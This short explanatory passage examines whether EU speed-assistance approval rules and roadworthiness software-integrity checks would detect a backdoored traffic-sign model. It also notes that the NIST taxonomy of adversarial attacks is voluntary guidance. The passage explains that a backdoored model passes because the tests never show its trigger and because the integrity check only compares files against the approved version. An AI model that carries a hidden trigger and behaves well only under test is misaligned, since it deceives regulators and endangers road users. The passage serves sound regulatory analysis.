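The EU's speed-assistance rules deal with ordinary reliability. A car must determine the limit from a numerical speed-limit sign no later than two seconds after passing it, but only if the sign meets certain conditions, such as having no significant damage, including vandalism, that materially affects its appearance. A backdoored model should pass because no sign in the test carries the trigger, though testing on undamaged signs makes sense for comparing cars. The rules also don't cover stop signs.

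The same rules require that inspectors be able to check the integrity of the system's software during periodic roadworthiness tests, where the car's technology allows it. This check can reveal changes made to the software since approval, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor already in the approved version, because the file in the car would match the original.

The official document that deals most directly with backdoors is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, published by NIST. According to an OECD summary, it pairs each category of attack with defences and assesses their limitations. But NIST describes the taxonomy as voluntary guidance, so a supplier has to follow it only if a contract or another rule requires it.
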